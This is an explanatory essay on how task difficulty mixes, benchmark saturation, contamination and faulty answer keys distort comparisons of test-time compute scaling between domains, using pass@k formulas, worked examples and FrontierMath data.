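# How task difficulty and benchmark saturation distort comparisons of test-time scaling across domains

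## What does it mean to say that one domain gains more from inference compute than another?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Answering a question then takes further computation, called test-time compute or inference compute. Whoever runs the model can vary the amount, for example by letting it reason at length before answering or having it attempt the same question fifty times. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) defines test-time scaling as increasing this computation without changing the weights.

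A domain is a subject or kind of task, such as mathematics, coding, planning or factual recall. Extra inference compute often improves answers, but by different amounts in different domains. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues reported this in *Eureka Inference-Time Scaling Insights* after running nine models on eight tasks.

This unevenness interests people who want to govern AI by regulating compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of what governing inference might involve, reports that existing rules and proposals cover training thoroughly but inference only briefly. The simplest way to fill that gap would be to cap test-time compute, either per question or for a whole workload. If coding needs a lot of test-time compute and medical advice needs little, a cap would restrict coding and barely affect medical advice. However, it is harder than it seems to draw such a conclusion from benchmark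 results.

### Ways of spending the budget

*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) sorts test-time scaling methods into four families. In a long chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate reasoning, and a larger budget lets it write more. In parallel sampling, it produces several independent answers, and a majority vote or a verifier (a procedure or model that judges the candidates) chooses among them. In multi-turn correction, the model criticises its earlier answer and revises it. Tree search builds a solution step by step, keeping several partial solutions and dropping those that look unpromising.

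The method of choosing among candidate answers can matter more than the number of candidates. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. One model solved 37.7% of the exercises with a single attempt at each. With a hundred attempts at each, it solved 77.5%, a gain of about 40 points, when the researchers used the exercise's own tests to pick out a working program. With the same hundred attempts, it solved only 44.5%, a gain of about 7 points, when they picked the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability.

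### How to read a returns curve

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Its basic score is pass@1, the probability that one attempt is correct, averaged over the questions. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt at some question succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

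pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's score is the average of these curves, one for each question, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out. Pass@k assumes a perfect verifier, since it counts a question as solved if any of the k answers is correct.

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that Codex-12B solved in a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At k = 10, the formula gives roughly 1.00, 0.84 and 0.05, which are gains of about 10, 67 and 4 percentage points. All three problems are Python exercises attempted by the same model, so the domain doesn't explain the differences in gain.

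From here on, those starting probabilities define difficulty, meaning how unlikely a given model is to solve a question at a stated low budget. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) describes the human counterpart from classical test theory, a difficulty index equal to the share of examinees who answer a question correctly. The two measures need not agree, and a question's difficulty for one model can differ from its difficulty for another. For example, a problem that Codex failed 199 times in 200 may be trivial for a later system.

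A returns curve plots score against budget, which can be measured in money, time or tokens (METR, 2026). OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) made this kind of plot familiar. It shows the o1 model's accuracy on AIME, a school mathematics competition, against compute. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the budget by the same factor.

Plotting compute on a logarithmic axis can make the returns look better than they are. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) explains that a straight line on such a chart means logarithmic returns, where constant progress requires exponentially more compute. If going from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds ten points, the next ten points take another 90 million. The line can't stay straight indefinitely, because scores stop at 100%. Over a wide enough range it forms an S, which is close to straight between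 about 20% and 80% and flatter towards both ends. The returns to test-time compute are the rise in score between two stated budgets, so they depend on which part of the S those budgets cover.

### From curves to caps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) drew such curves for recent models at very large budgets in *More compute, more capability*. It reported that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on two software engineering benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, performance rose by about 22%, with a maximum budget of 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model levelled off within the budget that evaluators usually allow.

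It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. Benchmark A rises more than benchmark B when the budget grows.
2. So domain A depends more on test-time compute than domain B.
3. So a cap on test-time compute restrains domain A more than domain B.

If A is software engineering and B is medicine, the conclusion is that a cap would slow programmers but not doctors. AISI does not draw this conclusion, and recommends only that evaluators report whole curves instead of single scores. But anyone considering a cap would naturally draw it from the curves, and each step of the inference can fail.

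Suppose that two schools test their pupils in September and again in June, and the second school sets a much easier paper. The average mark rises from 45 to 70 at the first school and from 88 to 93 at the second. The first school may teach better, but the larger gain is poor evidence for it. The second school's pupils could already answer most of the questions in September, so their average could rise by only twelve marks. The difficulty of the paper is a confounder because it differs between the schools and affects the gains whatever the quality of the teaching. A better comparison would give both schools the same paper, or use only questions that the two sets of pupils found equally hard in September. If the second school's pupils had seen the paper beforehand, their 88 would not show that it was easy.

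The parent's mistake is the same as the one above, with schools corresponding to domains, exam papers to benchmarks, and a year's teaching to a larger inference budget.

This kind of confounding occurs in benchmark research. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of why benchmarks saturate, found that multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones in the raw figures. But the multilingual benchmarks were also younger, with an average age of 32.9 months against 48.9, and older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. The paper concluded that age largely explained the apparent advantage.

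### Where each step can fail

The first step is safe as a report of scores, but the rise in score can understate what the compute achieved, because a benchmark near its maximum has little room to record an improvement. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level observed. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 scored high or very high on their saturation index. Their definition concerns differences between models, but the same compression of scores also hides differences between inference budgets.

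*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five inexpensive reasoning models on 100 programming tasks, first with one attempt and then with two, keeping whichever program passed more of the public examples. With the second attempt, GLM-5 rose from 66 tasks correct to 81, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stayed at 99, so the measured gain for coding depends on the model tested.

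Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in training data, can spoil the first step too. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways it happens: copied benchmark files, blog posts and worked solutions that preserve a problem's structure, practice material for fine-tuning, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. A model that has memorised an answer can give it at the lowest budget, so extra compute can improve the score less.

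Contamination can inflate scores on some benchmarks more than others. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model scored 40.00% pass@1 on AIME 2025 after training on a set that included the test questions of six benchmarks, compared with 21.67% after training on a clean set of similar size. On AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, it scored 77.50% with either training set. The experiment did not vary the test-time budget, so it shows only that the starting points of two scaling curves can shift by different amounts. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found the inflation largely uniform across 47 public models, which is somewhat reassuring for model rankings but does not guarantee that comparisons of gains between benchmarks are reliable.

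The second step generalizes from a benchmark to a domain, and the difficulty mix, meaning the share of questions at each level of difficulty, distorts the comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that extra compute added 9.0 points on hard questions, 8.5 on medium ones and very little on easy ones. A mathematics test made of easy questions and a law test made of hard ones would therefore suggest that extra compute helps in law but hardly at all in mathematics, and swapping the difficulty levels would reverse the result.

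Even a secure finding about domains would not establish the third step, because a cap's effect depends on the mix of difficulty in the work people actually want done. AISI's cybersecurity results show how much that effect can vary within a single domain. In its suite of narrow tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. AISI also runs The Last Ones, a long simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it on less than 30 million tokens. A cap of 10 million tokens per task would have kept those models from solving a modest share of the narrow tasks and from ever completing the long one.

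### What a fair comparison holds fixed

For only the domain to vary, the model, method, range of budgets, scoring scale and question difficulty must all stay the same.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), the AISI study behind the curves above, found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets. If a medicine curve came from last year's model and a coding curve from this year's, the gap between them would reflect both progress in models and differences between the subjects.

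Yang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of method can affect a comparison between domains. With two attempts, their five models gained an average of 6.2 points in programming and 0.7 in mathematics. With three attempts and the model itself as judge, mathematics gained 4.0 points and programming lost 8.6. These differences mostly reflect the methods, not the subjects. In two-way voting, a tie goes to the earlier answer, so voting cannot improve on the first answer when both are readable. Mathematics therefore had almost no chance to gain from a second attempt. With three attempts, the judging stage often returned no usable choice in programming, and the system submitted nothing. When the researchers kept the first available program in such cases, the loss of 8.6 points became a gain of 3.6, close to the figure for mathematics.

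The same caution applies to HealthBench's flat curve. McFadyen and colleagues note that weak scaling can mean either that compute does not help or that the protocol keeps it from helping. Models had a command line and a programming language on the software benchmarks but no tools on HealthBench. Lack of tools cannot fully explain the flat curve, since Humanity's Last Exam also had none and its scores rose. AISI suggests that compute helps most where a model can check its own work, which would be a real difference between domains. But the curve describes single runs of increasing length, and when the researchers divided a fixed budget among several shorter runs, the two benchmarks without tools improved most.

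The compute budgets for the two domains must cover the same range. When OpenAI's o3 model far outscored o1 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, Forethought objected in its essay that the cheapest o3 run had used more than ten times the compute of the low-compute version of o1, so the chart allowed no like-for-like comparison. AISI's figures have a milder form of this problem because they cover a tenfold increase in compute for software but at most a fivefold increase for academic questions.

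Benchmarks also differ in how they are scored. HealthBench awards partial credit against a rubric written by physicians, while the software benchmarks mark each task right or wrong, so a one-point gain on each may not be equivalent. The score a model could get by guessing differs too. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) uses both AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question. Blind guessing earns a quarter of the marks on GPQA Diamond and almost none on AIME.

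An evaluator can settle all of this before the first run, but difficulty is harder to control. Agarwal and colleagues met a small version of the problem. Their long stretches of reasoning came mostly from hard problems, so comparing long with short reasoning would partly have compared hard problems with easy ones. They therefore kept only the problems for which they had both long and short reasoning. Mathematics and medicine share no questions, so matching them requires a common measure of how hard each question is for the model. Yang and colleagues sampled their test tasks within strata of difficulty, but they still caution that task type, difficulty, feedback and protocol all change together from one domain to the next, so no contrast between two domains isolates the effect of any one of them.

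## How can the difficulty mix alone make two domains appear to scale differently?

Suppose a law question and a mathematics question respond to extra compute in the same way whenever they are equally hard for the model. Benchmarks in the two subjects can still produce very different returns curves if one contains more hard questions than the other. This is easiest to see with repeated sampling, where the model makes k separate attempts at each question, because a single number per question then determines the whole curve.

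### From one question to a benchmark

With independent attempts and a perfect verifier, a question that one attempt solves with probability p has pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a question has a success probability of s at the present budget, a tenfold increase raises that probability to 1 − (1 − s)^10, because it amounts to ten such batches of attempts. A question that starts at 1% gains about 9 points, and one that starts at 90% gains about 10. The largest possible gain is about 70 points, for a question that starts at about 23%.

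Each question therefore has a range of budgets in which it gains most, and this range is higher for harder questions. With p = 0.1, the most useful tenfold increase is from roughly 2 attempts to 24. With p = 0.001, it is from roughly 260 to 2,600. On a logarithmic axis, the two curves have almost the same shape, but the second is shifted right by a factor of about 100.

A benchmark's score is the average of these curves. If f(p) is the density of the success probabilities, which describes how the questions are spread between p = 0 and p = 1, then

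pass@k = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Nothing in this expression refers to the subject of the questions. Two benchmarks with the same f have the same curve, even if one is about contract law and the other about geometry.

Two benchmarks with the same average p, and therefore the same pass@1, can still separate as soon as the model gets a second attempt. The chance of failing a question on all k attempts, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of p (its graph bends upwards), so spreading the values of p out around the same average raises the average failure rate at every k above 1.

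### Three benchmarks made of the same questions

Consider a model for which every question is easy (p = 0.9), medium (p = 0.1) or hard (p = 0.001), whatever its domain. Three benchmarks, one from each of three domains, mix them differently. Benchmark A has 70% easy, 20% medium and 10% hard questions. Benchmark B has 20%, 60% and 20%, and benchmark C has 5%, 15% and 80%. The formula gives these scores and gains:

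| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 | Gain, 1 to 10 | Gain, 10 to 100 | Gain, 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 83% | 91% | 100% | 18.1 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| B | 24% | 59% | 82% | 100% | 35.3 | 22.6 | 18.1 |
| C | 6% | 16% | 28% | 100% | 9.5 | 12.0 | 72.4 |

Someone who stopped at ten attempts would report that domain B benefits most from test-time compute and domain C least. Between 10 and 100 attempts, C overtakes A. Between 100 and 10,000, C gains four times as much as B and eight times as much as A. C goes from benefiting least to benefiting most, even though questions of the same difficulty behave the same way in every domain.

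The reversal occurs because the question types improve at different numbers of attempts. Going from 1 attempt to 10 adds 10 points on easy questions, 55 on medium ones and less than 1 on hard ones, so the benchmark with the most medium questions gains most. By 100 attempts, the model has solved practically all the easy and medium questions. The remaining gains come from the hard ones, whose success probability climbs from about 10% to almost 100% with further attempts, so C gains most because it has the most hard questions.

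This error matters when setting a cap on attempts. If users would otherwise have made 10,000 attempts, a cap of ten lowers C's score by 84 points and A's by only 17, yet someone judging by the first tenfold increase would expect a cap to hurt C least.

B also shows that equal starting scores do not make a comparison fair. A benchmark on which every question had p = 0.24 would also start at 24%, but it would reach 94% at ten attempts, while B reaches 59%. A researcher who matched two domains on pass@1 alone could wrongly attribute this 35-point gap to the subject.

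### A power law that no single question follows

Real benchmarks do not come in three neat levels of difficulty, and their curves often look more regular than those in the table. A 2024 study of repeated sampling, *Large Language Monkeys*, found that over many attempts the scores of several models followed a power law,

−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b),

with constants a and b that differed between models and benchmarks. The left-hand side is zero at a perfect score. When the score is close to 100%, it nearly equals the share of questions still unsolved. The exponent b gives the speed of improvement: halving the left-hand side takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts.

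In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why b does not measure how well a domain responds to compute. On any single question, the failure rate after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. For a question with p = 0.01, the failure rate is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. They found this exponential fall on each mathematics problem they tested, even though the average failure rate over the same problems followed a power law.

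The questions with p close to zero determine how the unsolved share falls as attempts increase. After k attempts, the model has very probably solved the questions with p well above 1/k and has very probably not solved those with p well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of questions with p below 1/k. Suppose that 20% of a benchmark's questions have p below 1 in 100, 10% have p below 1 in 1,000, and 5% have p below 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts then roughly halves the unsolved share, which is a power law with b of about 0.3. The chance that any one question remains unsolved falls quickly once k exceeds 1/p, but the unsolved share falls slowly because harder questions remain.

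Schaeffer and colleagues prove the connection in both directions. Their first theorem starts from the questions. If the density near zero has the form

f(p) ≈ C·p^(b − 1), with C and b positive,

then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which here supplies only a constant. In plain words, if the number of very hard questions thins out towards p = 0 as a power of p, the benchmark follows a power law in k, and the thinning sets its exponent. A small b means that many questions lie extremely close to zero, so progress is slow.

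The second theorem runs the other way. If −log(pass@k) ≈ A·k^(−b) for large k, then the density must satisfy

f(p) ≈ (A/Γ(b))·p^(b − 1) as p approaches zero.

So a power law in the scores implies that particular concentration of very hard questions. The proof assumes that f is well behaved near zero and that the share of questions with p exactly zero is negligible, which leaves out questions the model can never solve. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the first result more briefly by substituting z = pk in the integral and letting k grow.

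The unsolved share does not always fall as a power law in k. In the simplest counterexample from Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, all questions have the same p, so the unsolved share falls exponentially, as the failure rate does for each question. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows more generally that if the density of p vanishes fast enough towards zero, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of k. Benchmarks A, B and C have no questions below p = 0.001, so their unsolved shares also eventually fall exponentially. The same is true of any finite benchmark that the model can solve completely, because even its hardest question has p above zero. A power law fitted to such a benchmark therefore holds only over a limited range of budgets.

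### What a fitted exponent describes

Schaeffer and colleagues used data from 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The attempts came from seven Pythia models, which share a design and range in size from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The fitted exponent rose with every step in size, from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. Halving −log(pass@k) therefore takes about 36 times as many attempts with the smallest model and about 6.5 times as many with the largest.

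The subject and the problems were the same for all seven models, so neither can explain a near-doubling of the exponent. The difficulty of each problem varied from model to model, which changed the distribution of p.

The fitted curves also show the same pattern as the invented benchmarks. Between 1 and 10 attempts, the largest model rises from about 1.6% to 17%, while the smallest stays below 1%. Between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, the largest gains about 15 points and the smallest about 14. If these curves had come from two domains instead of two models, a reader would have inferred a large difference in returns from the first range and almost none from the second.

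The theorems apply at very large k, where the score approaches 100%, but the smallest model's fitted score is only about 26% even at 10,000 attempts, so its fitted exponent may not be the one that would finally emerge. In support of the fits, Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated the exponents from the distribution of single-attempt success rates, and these estimates agreed closely with those fitted to the curves.

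The choice of questions affects the exponent as much as the choice of model does. Removing every problem below p = 0.001 would replace the power law with an exponential fall at large budgets. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that the power law arises partly because benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty and avoid questions that are too easy or too hard. They also suspect a selection effect, because researchers find a clean power law more interesting than an irregular curve. If they are right about design, a difference in exponents between a law benchmark and a coding benchmark partly reflects how each benchmark's designers chose their questions.

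Even a correct exponent doesn't show how many points extra compute will add. If trivial questions make up half of a benchmark, the unsolved share at every budget is half what it would be without them. The exponent at large k stays the same, but extra compute adds half as many points.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that estimating the exponent is harder than drawing a line through a few points. They warn that some datasets may follow no power law, and that where one exists it usually appears only at large k. They consider an unsolved share with two terms, A/k^α + B/k^β, where A is much larger than B and α is larger than β. The first term dominates at small budgets and the second at large ones. With A = 0.5, α = 1, B = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the apparent exponent is about 0.83 between 1 and 10 attempts and about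 0.25 between 100 and 10,000. A researcher with a small budget would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of extra attempts.

Pass rates after many attempts are usually predicted by fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues tested this method against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem from MATH and from Code Contests, a set of programming problems. It predicted poorly and often gave pass rates above 100%. They did better by fitting a distribution of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, to the counts of successes, and by devoting more of their attempts to problems that the model had rarely or never solved. They observe that distinguishing p = 0.25 from p = 0.75 does little to help predict the pass rate after many attempts, because that rate depends almost entirely on the hardest problems.

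A small pilot study hides differences among very hard questions. With ten attempts per question, a model fails every time on 99% of questions with a success probability per attempt of p = 0.001 and on 99.9% of those with p = 0.0001, so the two groups look the same. After 1,000 attempts per question, the model solves about 63% of the first group and 10% of the second. Two domains could therefore seem equally hard in a pilot but benefit very differently from more attempts.

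### Levi's model of the whole curve

The theorems describe only the far end of the curve, while most comparisons between domains use budgets well short of it. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, offers a formula for the whole range. He assumes that the questions' probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters. Levi writes the model in terms of failure probabilities. In terms of the success probability p, the density is proportional to

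p^(β − 1)·(1 − p)^(α − 1).

The parameter β controls how many questions lie close to p = 0, with a smaller β meaning more very hard ones. For a given β, a larger α means fewer easy questions. Averaging over this distribution gives, for large k,

pass@k ≈ M·(1 − c·k^(−β)),

where c = Γ(α + β)/Γ(α) and M is the highest score the model can reach. (Levi writes 𝒜 for M.) The exponent is β, as the theorems of Schaeffer and colleagues require, since the density behaves like p^(β − 1) near zero.

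Levi fitted the model to published curves for several language models on mathematics and coding tasks. He found β to be about 0.35 and α to be between 2 and 20. With M set to 1, the average single-attempt success rate is about 15% when α is 2 and under 2% when α is 20.

Two benchmarks at the ends of that range would have the same exponent but gain very different amounts from extra attempts. With β = 0.35 and α = 2, the full formula gives scores of about 15%, 49% and 76% at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. With α = 20, it gives about 2%, 13% and 47%. The first benchmark gains far more from the first tenfold increase, 34 points against 12, but the second gains more from the next one, 33 against 27. These distributions are smooth and their parameters come from real fits, so the reversal between A, B and C does not depend on having only three levels of difficulty.

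Levi also converts k attempts into compute by adding the compute needed to read the question once to the compute needed to write k answers. The total therefore depends on answer length. A hundred attempts at a one-line answer take much less compute than a hundred attempts at a long program. If a researcher plots scores against compute, the curve for a domain with longer answers shifts to the right even when the difficulty mix is the same.

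### When attempts are not independent

Everything so far assumes that attempts at a question are independent and have the same probability of success, p. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), which also models difficulty with a Beta distribution, states the same independence assumption. Plain repeated sampling meets these conditions almost by construction, because the model starts each attempt from the same prompt, under the same settings, with no memory of the others.

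The condition fails when attempts share part of their work. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* tested this with GPT-4o-mini on competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The researchers excluded problems that the model always or never solved, which left 75. For each problem, the model wrote five sketches of a solution in ordinary language, then 25 programs from each sketch. Among programs written from the same sketch, success rates moved towards 0% or 100%, meaning that nearly all of them worked or nearly all failed.

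Suppose one sketch in three is good, and a program works exactly when its sketch is good. If ten programs come from ten separate sketches, the probability that at least one works is about 98%. If all ten come from the same sketch, the probability is 33%, the same as for a single program. Both cases have p = 1/3 and k = 10, but the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k holds only for the first, where the programs succeed or fail independently.

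Levi shows that dependence between attempts is hard to detect from a curve. In an alternative version of his model, all questions have the same failure probability, but successive attempts become less independent, so k attempts count as fewer than k independent ones. In one setting, a thousand attempts count as about 7.5. This version and the original both fit the published curves well for large k, so a flattening curve may mean that the remaining questions are very hard or that the language model keeps repeating its mistakes.

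To test whether attempts are correlated, Levi trained a small image model on 400 pictures of clothing and had it reconstruct them repeatedly. Its errors were correlated from one attempt to the next. But he measured this by averaging over all the pictures, and some are presumably harder to reconstruct than others. Differences in difficulty alone would produce a correlation, even if the attempts at each picture were independent. The test therefore does not settle which explanation is right for his image model, let alone for language models.

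With plain sampling, a lack of variety pushes p towards 1 or 0, because a model that nearly always takes the same approach to a question will nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. This probably explains another result in the same coding study, which compared the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite with a version trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version solved more problems with one attempt, but the base version overtook it as the number of attempts grew. The researchers attribute the reversal to the base version's more varied answers, and saw it in many, though not all, of the models and benchmarks they tried.

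With independent attempts and a perfect verifier, the distribution of p completely determines the pass@k curve, so any difference between two domains' curves must come from their difficulty mixes. Domains with the same mix could scale differently only because of something the formula leaves out, such as an imperfect way of choosing among answers (majority voting, for instance, can settle on a common wrong one) or a method in which later work builds on earlier work.

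### Longer reasoning

In longer reasoning, each token depends on everything the model has written before, so extending a chain of thought does not add independent attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such dependent methods from their analysis, giving self-reflection and repairing programs based on test results as examples. No formula like 1 − (1 − p)^k predicts how a question's success probability will change when the model reasons for twice as long. The probability may barely change, rise sharply once the model has room to finish a calculation, or fall if the model abandons a correct answer.

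The averaging still holds, because a benchmark's score is the mean over its questions under any method. If w is the share of questions at each level of difficulty and g is the average gain at that level, the benchmark's gain is the sum of w × g over the levels. Suppose that a longer reasoning budget adds 2 points on easy questions, 12 on medium ones and 5 on hard ones in every domain. Benchmark A gains 4.3 points, B gains 8.6 and C gains 5.9. B appears to benefit twice as much as A only because its mix of difficulty is different. The mix matters unless every level of difficulty gains the same amount.

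With repeated sampling, p determines each g. With longer reasoning, researchers have to measure g, and questions that look equally hard at a low budget may not gain equally. For example, suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of answering each of two questions correctly, where one asks for a short proof and the other for an obscure date. Ten independent attempts and a perfect verifier would raise its success rate to 65% on both. If it instead thinks for ten times as long, it may well find the proof, but the extra thought will not help much with the date if the model never learned it.

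## How do ceilings and floors hide or exaggerate gains?

A score near 100% leaves little room for a larger budget to add points, but scores can also stall well below that. The reason matters to anyone considering a cap on the budget, and three limits are easy to confuse. The score ceiling is 100%. The answer-key ceiling is lower, because some correct answers to faulty questions are marked wrong. The selection ceiling applies when one of the model's attempts is correct but the system returns a different answer.

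### The score ceiling and saturation

Suppose a model answers all 50 questions on a test correctly with 10,000 tokens each, and does so again with 100,000. The larger budget may have made it much better at harder questions, but the test contains none. In *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, a paper on educational measurement, Choi (2026) explains that no statistical model can separate test-takers whose answers are identical. When Choi reanalysed data from a law school admission test, people with perfect scores were placed at 67%, 75% or 100% of full mastery, depending on the estimation method.

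Benchmarks usually stop separating models before anyone reaches 100%. To measure this, Akhtar and colleagues built an index from the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and index = exp(−R²),

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation, and close to 0 when it is much larger. In calculating SE, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results.

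For example, if the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 80% on a test of 100 questions, the index is 0.67, which they class as moderate saturation. With the same scores on 10,000 questions, the index is 0.02, which they class as low.

Of the 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, 14 had an index of at least 0.9. These counts depend on the settings. Fewer than half of the benchmarks stayed in the same class when the researchers used the top three models instead of the top five, and only about a fifth did when they changed how strongly the number of questions affects SE. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated was much more stable, with correlations of about 0.9 between settings.

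A benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because of how the saturation index is calculated. More questions mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same scores.

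Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. Whether the questions were multiple-choice or open-ended also made no detectable difference. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to saturate more slowly than others of similar age.

Extra compute can still have room to help when the index is high. Five models that all score about 40% would also produce an index near 1, and a larger budget could still add up to 60 points. Akhtar and colleagues call this clustering stagnation when the scores are not near a ceiling. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) likewise warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation failures, that no single raw score marks saturation. A researcher comparing budgets therefore needs to know both how far the scores are from their attainable maximum and whether the benchmark still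 separates models.

### Faulty questions

The attainable maximum may be well below 100%. If a share q of the questions has a wrong answer key, and the model never happens to give the wrong answer that the key demands, then

observed score = (1 − q) × true score.

Faulty questions shrink every measured gain in proportion to their share of the benchmark. With 5% of questions faulty, a true gain of 20 points appears as 19, and with 38% faulty it appears as about 12. Two domains could therefore respond identically to compute and still show gains about seven points apart because one benchmark had a worse answer key.

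A benchmark can realistically have errors in 38% of its problems. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist several hours, and the 50 hardest form Tier 4. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, reports errors in 42% of all the problems. In June 2026, the research organisation corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the lower tiers and removed 5, which implies that 43% had been faulty. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, a total of 38%.

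Some of the faults meant that correct answers earned no credit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a Tier 4 problem with a faulty automatic grader. When Epoch regraded the old solutions, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. A public problem from the lower tiers had a mistake in its statement, and several models had correctly answered the question as written. Akhtar and colleagues mention a similar weakness in software benchmarks, where some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject working programs.

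Repeated sampling can make a faulty answer key look like a limit of the model. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, which used the uncorrected problems in the lower tiers, GPT-5 solved 46% at least once in 32 runs, and all runs of all models combined solved 57%. Epoch took the levelling off in the solve rate as evidence of what the models could not do.

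The later count of errors means that some of what looked like exhausted returns to sampling may have been a limit set by faulty problems. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest attainable score was also about 57%. The close match is probably partly a coincidence, since a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty problem. Tools also mattered, as ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 problems that no other system did.

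According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 set and about 72.5% on the corrected one. Epoch calculates scores on the private problems, which numbered 48 before the correction and 41 after it, so the old score represents about 17 solved problems. Removing seven problems that the model had failed would raise its score to 17 out of 41, or 41%. Solving all twelve corrected problems as well would raise it to 29 out of 41, or 71%. The correction could therefore account for nearly all of the reported rise, but only if the model solved every corrected problem. Ordinary variation between runs or a change of settings may also have contributed.

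Tier 4 scores also rose from near the floor to near the ceiling in 14 months. The best score was about 5% when Epoch released the benchmark in July 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38% on the uncorrected problems. On the corrected set, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a 98% score for that model and described Tier 4 as saturated. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

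The test changed during the fourteen months in which scores rose from 5% to 97.6%. Besides correcting the problems, Epoch AI had raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens. Better models, larger budgets and a better answer key all contributed to the rise, and the headline scores do not separate their effects.

In July 2025, most Tier 4 problems were too hard for a moderate increase in inference compute to make much difference. By September 2026, the best model had only one problem left to solve, so a larger inference budget could have raised its score by at most one problem.

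GPT-6 Astra scored far lower on harder mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved mathematical problems and a budget of $300 for each. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%. A study that used this model to measure how much extra compute helps in mathematics could therefore find scores near the ceiling on Tier 4 and near the floor on the Erdős problems.

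### When the commonest answer is wrong

Majority voting needs no verifier, but it can stop improving with more samples even while the chance that at least one sample is correct keeps rising. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains why.

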